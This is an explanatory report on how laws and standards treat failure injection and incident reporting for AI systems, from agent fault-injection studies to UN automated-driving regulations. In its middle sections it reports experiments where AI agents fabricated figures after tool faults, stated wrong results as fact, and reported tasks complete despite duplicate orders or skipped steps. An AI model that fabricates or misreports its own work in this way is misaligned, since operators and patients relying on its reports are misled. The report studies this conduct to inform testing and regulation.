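# How laws and standards treat failure injection and incident reporting for AI systems

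## What failure injection and incident reporting are

Failure injection, which many engineers call "fault injection", means deliberately introducing a fault into a system to see how the system responds. An engineer might switch off a server, corrupt a reply from a database or send a car's computer a false sensor signal. Incident reporting means telling an authority about a real failure. Hardware engineers were injecting faults into chips by the 1990s, and aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long-established systems for reporting accidents. Legislators and standards bodies have only recently begun to apply either practice to AI systems.

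Failure injection and incident reporting both give evidence of resilience, which is a system's ability to keep working acceptably, or to stop safely and recover, when something goes wrong inside or around it. Failure injection can provide that evidence before anyone gets hurt, but only about faults that somebody thought to inject. Incident reports can cover unforeseen faults, but only after an incident has happened.

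### From fault to failure

Engineers use *failure*, *error* and *fault* to mean different things, though people use them interchangeably in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

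Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI agent to reorder medicines. The agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software, known as tools. One tool reports how many boxes are on the shelf. To save time, it stores recent answers, but a programmer has mistakenly set them to expire after a day instead of a minute. That setting is a fault, though it does no damage while stock barely changes. One morning the wards take forty boxes, and the stored figure is now wrong, which is an error. When the tool sends that figure to the agent, the tool fails.

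Avižienis and colleagues describe one component's failure as an external fault to the next component that relies on it, here the agent. The agent's working text now contains a wrong number (an error), so the agent places no order (a failure), and the hospital is heading for a shortage. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the links in this chain activation, propagation and causation.

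The chain can stop at any step. An error may never cause a failure if the system has redundancy or if nothing uses the bad data. For example, an agent that compared the stock count with the morning's dispensing log would catch the mismatch. Failure injection tests whether such a check exists and works.

Stale data is a hard test for an AI agent because no error message comes with it. When a tool times out, the agent receives an error message and can try again, but an old stock count looks exactly like a fresh one. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a set of tests for AI agents, injects both kinds of fault, returning some as error messages and others as altered versions of the real reply. The faults include stale data, timeouts, truncated replies and changed data formats.

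The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault means that someone has to decide what counts as the cause. One investigator might blame the expiry setting, another the designer who let the agent accept a count with no time on it, and a third the manager who stopped the weekly shelf check. All three could be right, since Avižienis and colleagues observe that failures often have several coexisting faults behind them. A root-cause analysis traces an incident to the conditions that produced it, so a law that requires one also requires the investigator to judge where to stop.

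### From radiation chambers to Chaos Monkey

A safety-critical computer may run for years between failures, so engineers who want to study its failures have to cause some. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, surveyed the methods in use by 1997. Some laboratories attached probes to a chip's pins and forced the wrong voltage onto them. Others used radiation. For example, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden put a two-processor computer in a vacuum chamber and aimed heavy ions at one processor. They used the other as a reference, so any disagreement between the two revealed a flipped bit.

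The kind of fault injected affects which defences a test exercises. A team in Vienna compared pin probes, radiation and electromagnetic interference on the same machine. The probes were better at exercising the error detectors outside the processor, while radiation and interference were better at exercising the checks in software. A machine could therefore look well defended against one kind of injected fault while its other defences remained almost untested.

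By then interest was shifting to software that imitates hardware faults, for instance by overwriting a value in memory. This needed no expensive equipment and could target applications and operating systems, but it could not inject faults into parts of the machine that software cannot access. Hsueh and colleagues also noted that any kind of failure injection covers only emulated faults and cannot supply a figure such as the mean time between failures. A regulator who receives clean results therefore learns how the system handled those particular faults, but not how often they will occur.

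The video-streaming company Netflix made failure injection widely known. In a blog post, Netflix (2011) described Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers while they are serving customers. It ran during business hours with engineers standing by. Netflix compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon, so that you know how to change a tyre if one goes flat on the motorway at night.

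Six years later, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, turned the habit into an experimental method. Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix was the number of video streams that customers start each second. They predict that the measure will hold steady despite a given fault, then inject the fault for one group of users and compare that group with a control group. For example, to test the service that records where a viewer stopped watching, they would make it fail for a small share of users and check that those users still started as many videos. In larger exercises, engineers simulate the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud by redirecting its traffic.

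Failure injection has to be repeated as a system changes. Netflix's engineers changed the live system hundreds of times a day, and Basiri and colleagues argue that each change lowers confidence in earlier results, so they automate the experiments and keep running them. The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose developer replaces the model every few months.

Netflix's measure works less well for AI agents. When streaming breaks, fewer streams start. But the pharmacy agent with an old stock count would keep closing tasks at its usual pace, so a count of completed tasks would not reveal the error. To detect it, someone has to know what the right outcome was. Gupta therefore checks the final state of a simulated system, such as whether a booking is confirmed for the right passenger, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did.

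Experiments on a live service can also hurt the people who use it. Netflix reduces this risk by limiting some faults to a few users and stopping an experiment early if internal measurements look bad, but Basiri and colleagues leave engineers to judge how to balance realism against risk.

### How it differs from other tests

Developers run many kinds of tests on AI systems, and a law that requires one kind does not necessarily require the others. The kinds are easiest to distinguish by what the tester disturbs and what they then measure.

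| Test | What the tester disturbs | What the tester measures | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy testing | Nothing | Share of correct results on typical cases | Does the agent order the right amount when the stock count is right? |
| Robustness testing | The input or the wording of the task | Whether results hold steady | Does a misspelt or reworded request lead to the same order? |
| Failure injection | A component or service that the system relies on | Detection, containment and recovery | What does the agent do with yesterday's stock count? |
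| Penetration testing | The security defences | Whether an intruder gets in, and how far | Can an outsider break into the stock tool? |
| Red-teaming | The system's behaviour, through hostile or devious use | Whether the system does something it should not | Can a user talk the agent into ordering opioids without authority? |

Writers distinguish robustness from resilience in different ways. Avižienis and colleagues define robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, so the old stock count would belong in a robustness test. Gupta uses the word only for how well agents handle reworded tasks, and scores tolerance of broken tools separately. The agents succeeded less often under both conditions. The narrower definition is more practical for AI because an agent may cope well with a broken tool and still misread a reworded task.

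Unlike failure injection, penetration testing and red-teaming assume an opponent. Avižienis and colleagues call a malicious external fault an attack. The pharmacy agent might receive the same wrong number from a careless programmer's cache or from an intruder, and it might respond the same way. But a red team looks for the weakest point it can exploit, so it has little reason to test an ordinary accident such as an expired cache. A regulator who has only a red-team report may know very little about how the system behaves when a server fails.

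### Hazard, near miss and incident

Reporting rules start with harm, at the other end of the chain. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a sequence of four stages. A hazard is a condition in the system, such as the wrong expiry setting. It becomes a situation once the system interacts with the outside world, such as when the hospital connects the agent to its real stock. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a pharmacist spots the empty shelf and phones a supplier. If nobody spots it and a patient misses a dose and falls ill, that is a harm event.

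The most widely discussed official definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Expert and government groups deliberated for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. The outcome, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out, divides events by whether harm has actually occurred. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

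- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health or comparably grave damage of the other kinds. An AI disaster, the most severe category, disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

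Definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim count them as incidents and add that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025. The difference affects what gets reported. If a statute uses the OECD's term "incident" and leaves out "hazard", it would not require a report of the pharmacist's phone call, although people could learn the same lesson from it as from the patient's illness.

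The OECD's wording also separates incidents from failures in the engineering sense. Many failures harm nobody and so are not incidents. The phrase "development, use or malfunction" covers harm from the misuse of a system that worked exactly as designed. It also covers harm before release; Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. On a natural reading, it would cover harm during a test too.

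These definitions are not legally binding. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps them and adds 29 criteria for describing an event, seven of them mandatory, as a template that countries can adopt alongside their own laws. For legal purposes, an incident is roughly an unwanted event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set for it, but the exact definition depends on the law.

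### Three ways to demand resilience

A legislator who wants resilient systems can require a particular test, a particular outcome or documentation. This division follows *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, while performance-based rules prescribe results. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to find its own hazards, choose its own remedies and, often, keep records.

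For the pharmacy agent, a rule of the first type might require giving the agent a stock count that is 24 hours out of date and recording what it does. A rule about outcomes might forbid letting listed medicines run out because a single data source failed. A document rule would require the supplier to list every data source whose failure could harm a patient, decide how to test for each failure, and keep the results for an inspector. The types can overlap. A prescribed test with a pass mark sets both a procedure and a result, and Coglianese and Lazer would class it as a performance standard.

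Food safety shows how the third type works. Inspectors in American meat plants used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Regulations issued in 1996 required each plant to map its process, identify the points where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point and log what happened. Inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples, but the plant needs no prior approval. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach suits industries where firms differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure results.

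That description fits much of AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake, because everyone knows what a brake is for. But a general-purpose model has too many uses for one fixed test to cover. They consider the EU AI Act's treatment of high-risk systems largely management-based, although the Act bans certain uses outright.

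A document rule is weak because the firm chooses which faults to look for. The pharmacy supplier could file a thorough plan that never mentions cached data. Coglianese and Crum answer that outsiders can review the plan. They suggest that a reviewer might have asked for more night testing before an autonomous vehicle struck and killed a woman on a dark Arizona road in 2018. They may be right, but only if the reviewer thinks of the missing test and has the standing to insist on it. They also cite studies that found less toxic pollution and less foodborne illness after management-based rules came in. That evidence is encouraging, but it comes from industries with much more settled ways of measuring harm.

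Reporting duties can also be management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer treat a disclosure rule as an elementary form of it when the rule is meant to make managers pay attention to the harm their firm does.

### Four questions for any legal regime

Laws on AI mix these approaches and use words such as "testing", "robustness" and "incident" in different senses. Four questions make them comparable.

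1. **Must anyone make the system fail on purpose?** A general duty to test, or to ensure robustness, may leave a company free to comply without injecting a single fault.
2. **Which failures must a company report, to whom and how fast?** The answer turns on the reporting threshold, meaning the conditions an event must meet before the law requires a report, and on whether near misses can meet it.
3. **Does a failure caused by a test count?** If it does, the companies that test hardest may have the most to report. If it does not, a test that escapes its limits and harms outsiders may never reach the authority.
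4. **What record must the company keep, and who checks it?** A useful test record contains the plan, the version of the system, the faults injected, the logs, the results and the fixes. The checker may be a regulator, a paid auditor or nobody outside the company.

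## Failure-injection experiments on AI agents

Researchers published a series of failure-injection experiments on AI agents in 2026. Most follow the same steps, which a law or standard could specify as a procedure. The results depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Agents often cope with a fault that produces an error message, but when a fault produces a plausible but wrong reply, they tend to carry on and report success.

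### One experiment, step by step

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a test bench with 120 scenarios for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. In one scenario, the agent has to find the most recent figure for India's population. The injected fault resembles the pharmacy's old stock count.

The tester first chooses a boundary, a point where the agent exchanges information with something else. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built a tool that injects faults at three boundaries: language model calls, tool calls, and messages between agents. The population scenario uses the tool-call boundary.

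| Boundary | Typical faults | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Timeout, rate limit, network error, malformed output | The model's provider refuses a request because the hospital has sent too many |
| Tool call | Timeout, server error, denied permission, renamed field, stale, partial or empty data | The stock tool returns yesterday's count |
| Message between agents | Delay, loss, truncation, corruption, replay of an old message | An agent that approves orders receives only half of one |

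Engineers can also inject faults inside the model, much as the Chalmers team did with a processor. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes flipping two bits in one of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) while leaving the tools intact.

The boundary at which a fault is injected affects the result. Seyedghorban's team injected a single one-second delay into ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The delay lengthened the whole job by an average of 48 seconds when applied to a model call and 59 seconds when applied to a message between agents. The medians were only about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average.

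Next the tester defines the fault by specifying what changes, at which call, and for how long. In the population scenario, the injector replaces a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion. The reply still gives the figure's year, so a careful agent could notice the change.

AgentCheck uses matched trials. It first runs the agent without a fault and stores every tool reply. It then runs the same task again, replaying the stored replies but changing only one, so any difference between the runs probably comes from the fault. A third run can repeat the fault with a proposed fix in place.

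The tester also has to confirm that the fault reached the agent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55 of the 450 runs assigned a fault never received one, 29 of them because the agent never called a tool. Success in such a run is not evidence of resilience. Excluding these runs raised the measured drop in task scores from 60% to 67%.

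The last step is scoring, which has to cover at least whether the agent finished the task correctly, whether it recovered from the fault, and whether any failure was silent. A failure is silent when the system delivers a wrong result with no sign of a problem. Three of the five agent set-ups that Mazumder and Lia tested failed silently on the population question, giving the 2011 census figure as current. The other two gave the 2024 figure.

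Scorers can disagree about how an agent behaved. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), two AI judges agreed on only 67% of runs when they sorted them into detailed categories of behaviour. They agreed on 94% when they compared each final answer with a known correct one and labelled it "correct", "fabricated" or "honest failure".

A correct outcome can also hide a skipped step. *AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) scored the final state of a software project separately from the steps the task required. In its main experiment, 318 of 1,879 scored runs reached the right state but failed the full requirements, and in 311 of those the agent had skipped files or records it was supposed to read first. Similarly, a pharmacy agent might order the right amount by luck without checking the shelf, and a test of the final order alone would not reveal the skipped check.

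### Visible errors and silent failures

Agents looked fairly robust in the earliest of these experiments. For *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta tested agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 1,280 trials across 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling returns. In the trials with injected faults, each tool call had a 15–20% chance of going wrong. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while one that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%).

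Gupta also tested different kinds of fault separately and concluded that rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, did the most damage. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits (93.75%) and 79 of 80 with timeouts (98.75%). This difference is too small to rank the faults with any confidence.

AgentCheck shows a much larger gap between pass rates for visible errors and for bad data. It has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. The five set-ups passed an average of 8.6 to 10 of the ten scenarios for each of timeouts, server errors, denied permissions and renamed data fields. For each of stale, contradictory, irrelevant and empty data, the average was between 4.2 and 5.2. Total scores out of 120 ranged from 77 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 105 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which still passed only 29 of the 40 bad-data scenarios.

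Fixes for visible errors did little to help with bad data. When Mazumder and Lia made Llama's tools retry automatically, its score on timeouts rose from 3 to 10, but its score on stale data fell from 4 to 3. Small differences in these scores mean little, because Llama passed 8 of the 10 server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only 5 in the baseline for the test of fixes.

Kaynar and colleagues found the same pattern with real files and databases. In 2,100 runs with an injected fault, between 6% and 26% of each model's runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The worst fault was partial data, which led to fabrication in 38% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct total was 48,750. But when the operating system denied access to a file, 78% of runs ended with the agent admitting failure or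 giving no result.

When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents mostly accepted it at once rather than fabricating after many failed retries. In 91% of runs, they repeated the call at most once. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise attributes most fabrication to failures that the agent's input does not declare. When the prompt included one added sentence naming a way to report failure, dishonest answers fell by an order of magnitude.

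Messages between agents can fail silently too. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 15,882 faults to teams of agents working on 100 tasks, and 80% of the faulted runs failed. Where the records were complete enough to judge, 21% of failures were silent, meaning the work continued with no immediate failure signal. When messages arrived with some of their content missing, 76% of failures were silent. No failures were silent when the message carrying the evidence for a final decision never arrived.

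A test that only makes services unavailable is a poor way for a regulator to assess AI agents, because dead servers and timeouts are not only the easiest faults to inject but also the ones agents are most likely to notice.

### An order placed twice

Some faults make an agent do too much. Suppose the pharmacy's stock count is right this time, and the agent orders 40 boxes at €12 each. The supplier's server is slow, and the agent receives a timeout before the order goes through. The 90-second delay below comes from an experiment in Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026); the other times are invented.

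| Time | Event | Orders at the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The agent orders 40 boxes | 0 |
| 9:00:30 | The agent receives a timeout | 0 |
| 9:00:40 | The agent checks the supplier's order list and finds nothing | 0 |
| 9:00:45 | The agent orders again and receives confirmation | 1 |
| 9:01:00 | The agent reports that it has ordered 40 boxes | 1 |
| 9:01:30 | The first order goes through | 2 |

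The hospital gets 80 boxes instead of 40, and a bill for €960 instead of €480. The agent completed its task and sensibly checked before trying again. A test that only checked for at least 40 boxes on order would record a success. The tester has to count the orders at the supplier to find the error.

Li counted completed actions in this way across 25,930 trials. With delayed requests like this one, the six strongest models repeated the action in 56% of trials. If the pharmacy's agent did the same, 100 trials would produce about 56 double orders. In 90% of all trials with a repeated action, the agent reported the task as complete. At that rate, about 50 of the 56 double orders would be silent failures.

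More careful checking cannot fully solve the problem. Li proves this by comparing a first order that is lost with one that is only late. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout and then an empty order list. If the order is lost, an agent that always completes the task must eventually reorder, say within ten minutes. If the order is instead delayed beyond that point, the agent has seen the same things, so it also reorders and the hospital gets two deliveries. Waiting helps only if the supplier guarantees a maximum delay.

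The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to an order and reuses when it retries. The supplier's system acts on each key only once. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, the share of trials with a repeated action fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining repeats came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry. The test therefore partly measures the supplier's system, which the maker of the agent may not control.

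In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested the software that carries out a model's instructions. Xu recorded 96 responses from two models and replayed them while crashing the software, dropping replies and sending requests twice. Simple versions of the software repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials. A full version, which had keys, a permanent log and a check of the target system after a crash, never repeated it. In further trials with lost or delayed replies, the simple versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 and the full version in none. In the simple versions' other 34 trials, the target system would not accept the action twice.

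When Xu removed the check after a crash, the software still repeated no actions, but in all 100 relevant trials it could not determine whether the action had taken place. A pharmacist would then have to phone the supplier to find out. The full version of the protection ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one, and when Xu stopped it from saving its own records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

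Xu's experiment had 7,513 trials on each of two computer platforms, but they all reused the same 24 cases, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The trials also didn't use a live model, so the results describe the surrounding software and not how an agent would decide what to do next.

### Whether better models help

The five main experiments used these models:

| Study | Models | Size |
|---|---|---|
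| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 1,280 trials |
| Mazumder and Lia | Gemini 2.5 Flash (in two set-ups), DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini | 120 scenarios for each of five set-ups |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B | 1,350 trials |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | 15,882 applied faults |
| Xu | Recorded responses from GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7,513 trials on each of two platforms |

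The Gemini 2 and GPT-4 models are well out of date. By September 2026, Li was testing their successors, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that using a larger model does not make an agent more fault-tolerant. They compared two open models from OpenAI, one with about six times as many parameters as the other, on 25 tasks in three software frameworks. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. It also finished slightly fewer of its faulted runs (91% against 96%), though that difference could be due to chance.

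The experiment found no advantage for the larger model, but this is weak evidence that size makes no difference. The margin of error on the share of the score retained is nearly 40 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed an advantage. Both models also come from one family.

Li's results suggest that better models help with some faults but not others. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, GPT-4.1 repeated the action in 83% of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did because it checked first. With delayed requests, GPT-6 Astra still repeated the action in 25% of trials. When the network delivered a request twice without any error message, GPT-6 Astra had no sign of a fault to investigate, and the action was repeated in 74% of trials. The other recent models did about as badly.

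Advice on how to recover can make an agent perform worse. When Sachin Gupta gave GPT-6.1 Sol guidance about its unfinished steps, the model did worse than with a neutral reminder in 17 of 215 matched pairs of trials and better in none. A developer who adds a fix after a failed test therefore needs to rerun the test, including on tasks the agent used to pass.

How agents are arranged can matter more than which model they use. Zhou and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the one that gave evidence a second route to the final decision, 53% of runs with injected faults succeeded, compared with about 3% in the other two. Switching to that arrangement rescued 19–27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The experiment's design favours the second route, because five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the message that this route bypasses. The advantage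 almost vanished when a fault occurred earlier. Silent failures occurred in about 17% of runs with or without the second route.

A test result therefore covers one particular combination of model, tools and layout. If the hospital keeps the model but connects it to a different supplier, the old results may no longer apply.

### Where the faults come from

Every experiment needs a fault profile, a list of faults with a probability for each. Gupta injected faults into some tool calls at random, and a retry often worked. Iannillo and colleagues mostly used permanent faults. That difference probably explains much of the gap between agents that usually succeeded and agents that lost 60% of their score.

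Most researchers choose these probabilities by judgment, but Iannillo and colleagues tried to base theirs on evidence. They collected public discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 MCP projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI model classified 57,240 of these discussions by the kind of failure and how long it lasted, and two researchers checked a sample of 117. Of the 13,824 discussions that described a usable failure, 9,075 described a permanent fault that returns an error message, so the injector selects that fault with a probability of 66%.

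Public reports are a skewed sample of failures. People report faults that persist and that they can reproduce, so a tool that fails for ten seconds and then recovers rarely leads to a bug report. The resulting profile assigns 91% of the probability to permanent faults and less than 1% to faults that occur once and disappear. Iannillo and colleagues note that 61% of 520 software faults in a study of space missions were also reproducible. That supports giving permanent faults the most weight, though not a figure as high as 91%.

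Silent faults are probably under-reported as well, because nobody reports an error they have not noticed. The injector also leaves out truncated and partial replies, which caused the most fabrication in Kaynar et al. and the most silent failures in Zhou et al. An agent could therefore do well on this profile and still have a serious weakness.

Bug reports also omit the number of successful tool calls, so they can show how common one kind of failure is relative to another, but not how often tool calls fail. Ten reported failures of the stock tool could mean a failure rate of one call in a hundred or one in a million.

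For these reasons, Iannillo and colleagues call their profile "a stress test rather than a certification instrument". A stress test applies harsh conditions to find out what breaks, and it can compare two designs under the same conditions. Certifying an agent as reliable enough for ordinary use would require realistic fault rates, a pass mark and enough trials to support the claim. Mazumder and Lia similarly caution that a fix confirmed by AgentCheck means only that the agent now handles one fault in one scenario.

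A regulator that chose test faults from its own incident reports would face the same bias, since those reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. The operator's logs could correct part of this bias, because they record successful calls as well as failed ones. But the logs would not reveal an outdated stock count unless someone later compared it with the stock on the shelf.

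## Automated driving, where approval can require injected faults

Rules on automated driving come closer than most to combining failure injection with incident reporting. In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, an authority simulates a fault in an automated car before approving it, and the manufacturer must report critical incidents once the cars are on the road. US federal law requires no such test, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies mainly on crash reports.

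The UN rules come from a forum of governments at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under type approval, a national authority checks a new type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other countries that apply the same regulation accept the result. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver looks away but stays ready to take over. The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

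### A simulated fault in the approval test

Annex 4 of Regulation 157 contains the failure-injection test. The authority picks one unit of the system, such as a radar, applies the output signals the unit would send if it had an internal fault, and checks how the whole system reacts. The authority must test at least one unit this way, but it may not test several simultaneous failures.

Suppose the authority picks the forward radar. The test might go as follows:

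1. The tester looks up the radar in the manufacturer's failure analysis, which predicts that the car will notice a lost signal and ask the driver to take over.
2. With the car driving itself on a test track, the tester replaces the radar's signal with the one a broken radar would send.
3. The tester records whether the car detects the fault, what it tells the driver and how it moves.
4. The tester compares the results with the prediction. They have to agree well enough to confirm that the manufacturer's safety concept works.

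If the driver ignores the request to take over, the regulation requires the car to stop itself. Unless the failure is severe, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins slowing to a stop. During that wait, the system has to keep driving safely with whatever parts still work, covering 167 metres at 60 km/h or 361 metres at 130 km/h.

How much the test reveals depends on the fault the authority chooses. A radar that stops sending data resembles a tool that times out, which AI agents usually notice, while a radar that keeps sending its last good picture is more like the pharmacy's old stock count. Annex 4 allows either fault, since the tester can apply any signal that a faulty unit might produce, but an authority could meet the minimum with one easy fault in one unit. The single-fault limit also excludes combinations, such as a frozen radar and a dirty camera, that could cause a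 system to fail when it relies on each sensor to compensate for the other.

### The documents behind the test

The manufacturer's documents have to cover far more faults than the authority can inject. The manufacturer describes the system's functions, layout and operating limits, declares the system free of unreasonable risk, and explains how it responds to failures, for example by switching to a backup. An analysis must show how the system behaves after each hazard or fault that could affect safety. One common method is to list every part and trace the effects of each way it could fail. Another is to start with a dangerous event, such as unintended braking, and trace its possible causes.

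The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles treats these systems as so complex that manufacturers' documents have to supplement the tests. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer gives the authority a formal package and keeps the confidential analysis, which the authority can inspect on site. The manufacturer must keep that material for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

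Annex 4 also requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents in cars on the road and report critical ones, such as a collision with another road user, to the approval authority. It doesn't set a fixed number of days for reporting. A recorder in the car logs when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, stops the car by itself or has a severe failure.

Authorities do not automatically learn what other authorities know. To address this, the carmakers' international association, OICA, has proposed in *UN R157* (2026) that authorities have 14 days to upload information on remedial action to a shared database.

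### The 2026 UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum adopted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, including those with no driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the regulation's central requirement is that a system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

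The new regulation gives fixed tests a smaller role. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that it relies more on three other elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria:

- a safety management system, meaning the manufacturer's organisation and procedures for finding and controlling risks;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough;
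- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service.

In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is mostly management-based regulation. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) also reports that auditors must examine the management system, simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria, and each vehicle must carry a data recorder.

UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) treats performance in failure situations as part of the assessment and covers how an authority runs its own confirmatory tests. The approach lets the manufacturer choose many of the faults, which is the usual weakness of management-based rules. But a good manufacturer could inject thousands of faults in simulation, far more than an authority could try on a track.

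The human-driver standard can also be interpreted in different ways. One proposal for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver if they explain their choice, and would not presume that any method is better than another. One company might compare its cars with a mathematical model of an attentive driver and another with crash data from real drivers, and both could pass even if their cars had quite different levels of safety.

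An annex lists the occurrences that manufacturers must report. In explanatory wording proposed for that annex, the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) links reporting to analysis and system updates, so that reports lead to repairs.

Regulation 185 may take longer to enter into force than the roughly one month that UN News reported in June for the new framework. Regulation 157 was adopted in June 2020 and entered into force seven months later, in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The same interval would put Regulation 185's entry into force in January 2027. The guidance will probably come later still, since UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adoption.

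The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that do not use the UN's type-approval system, including the United States. The regulation does not bind these countries directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, but can decline by giving the forum written reasons.

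### What the engineering standards recommend

Most of the practical detail on injecting faults into cars is in ISO 26262, a voluntary international standard on failures in vehicle electronics. It sorts hazards into four levels, A to D, according to how badly they could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Unintended full braking on a motorway would rank near the top.

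ISO 26262 lists test methods for each stage of development and rates them for each safety level. It recommends fault injection at the lower levels and highly recommends it at the upper ones, though the dividing line varies by stage. Engineers inject faults into chips, software and the assembled system. A manufacturer can replace even a highly recommended method with others if it justifies them.

Injecting faults checks whether each protective mechanism works in time. If a bit flips in the memory of a braking computer, for example, a monitor might catch the error and switch to a backup. Under the standard, engineers work out how long the car can tolerate the fault before it becomes dangerous. If that limit is 100 milliseconds, a monitor that takes 300 fails the test even though it finds the error.

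An AI component can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. Suppose a camera's neural network misses a pedestrian carrying a large mirror because its training images contained nothing similar. The chip and the code worked as designed, so injecting faults by flipping bits would not reveal the problem. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI components. It calls for safety requirements on both the training data and the model, an analysis of what could cause the model's errors, monitoring in use, and an argument that the evidence shows the component is safe.

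Besides making the camera fail, a tester might show the network scenes that its training data lacked. Showing it such scenes is closer to robustness testing than to failure injection, and an AI driving system needs both kinds of testing.

### Crash reports in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and none of those standards requires an automated driving system to pass a test with an injected fault. NHTSA's main source of information is a standing order to report crashes, which it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with the order, currently 106.

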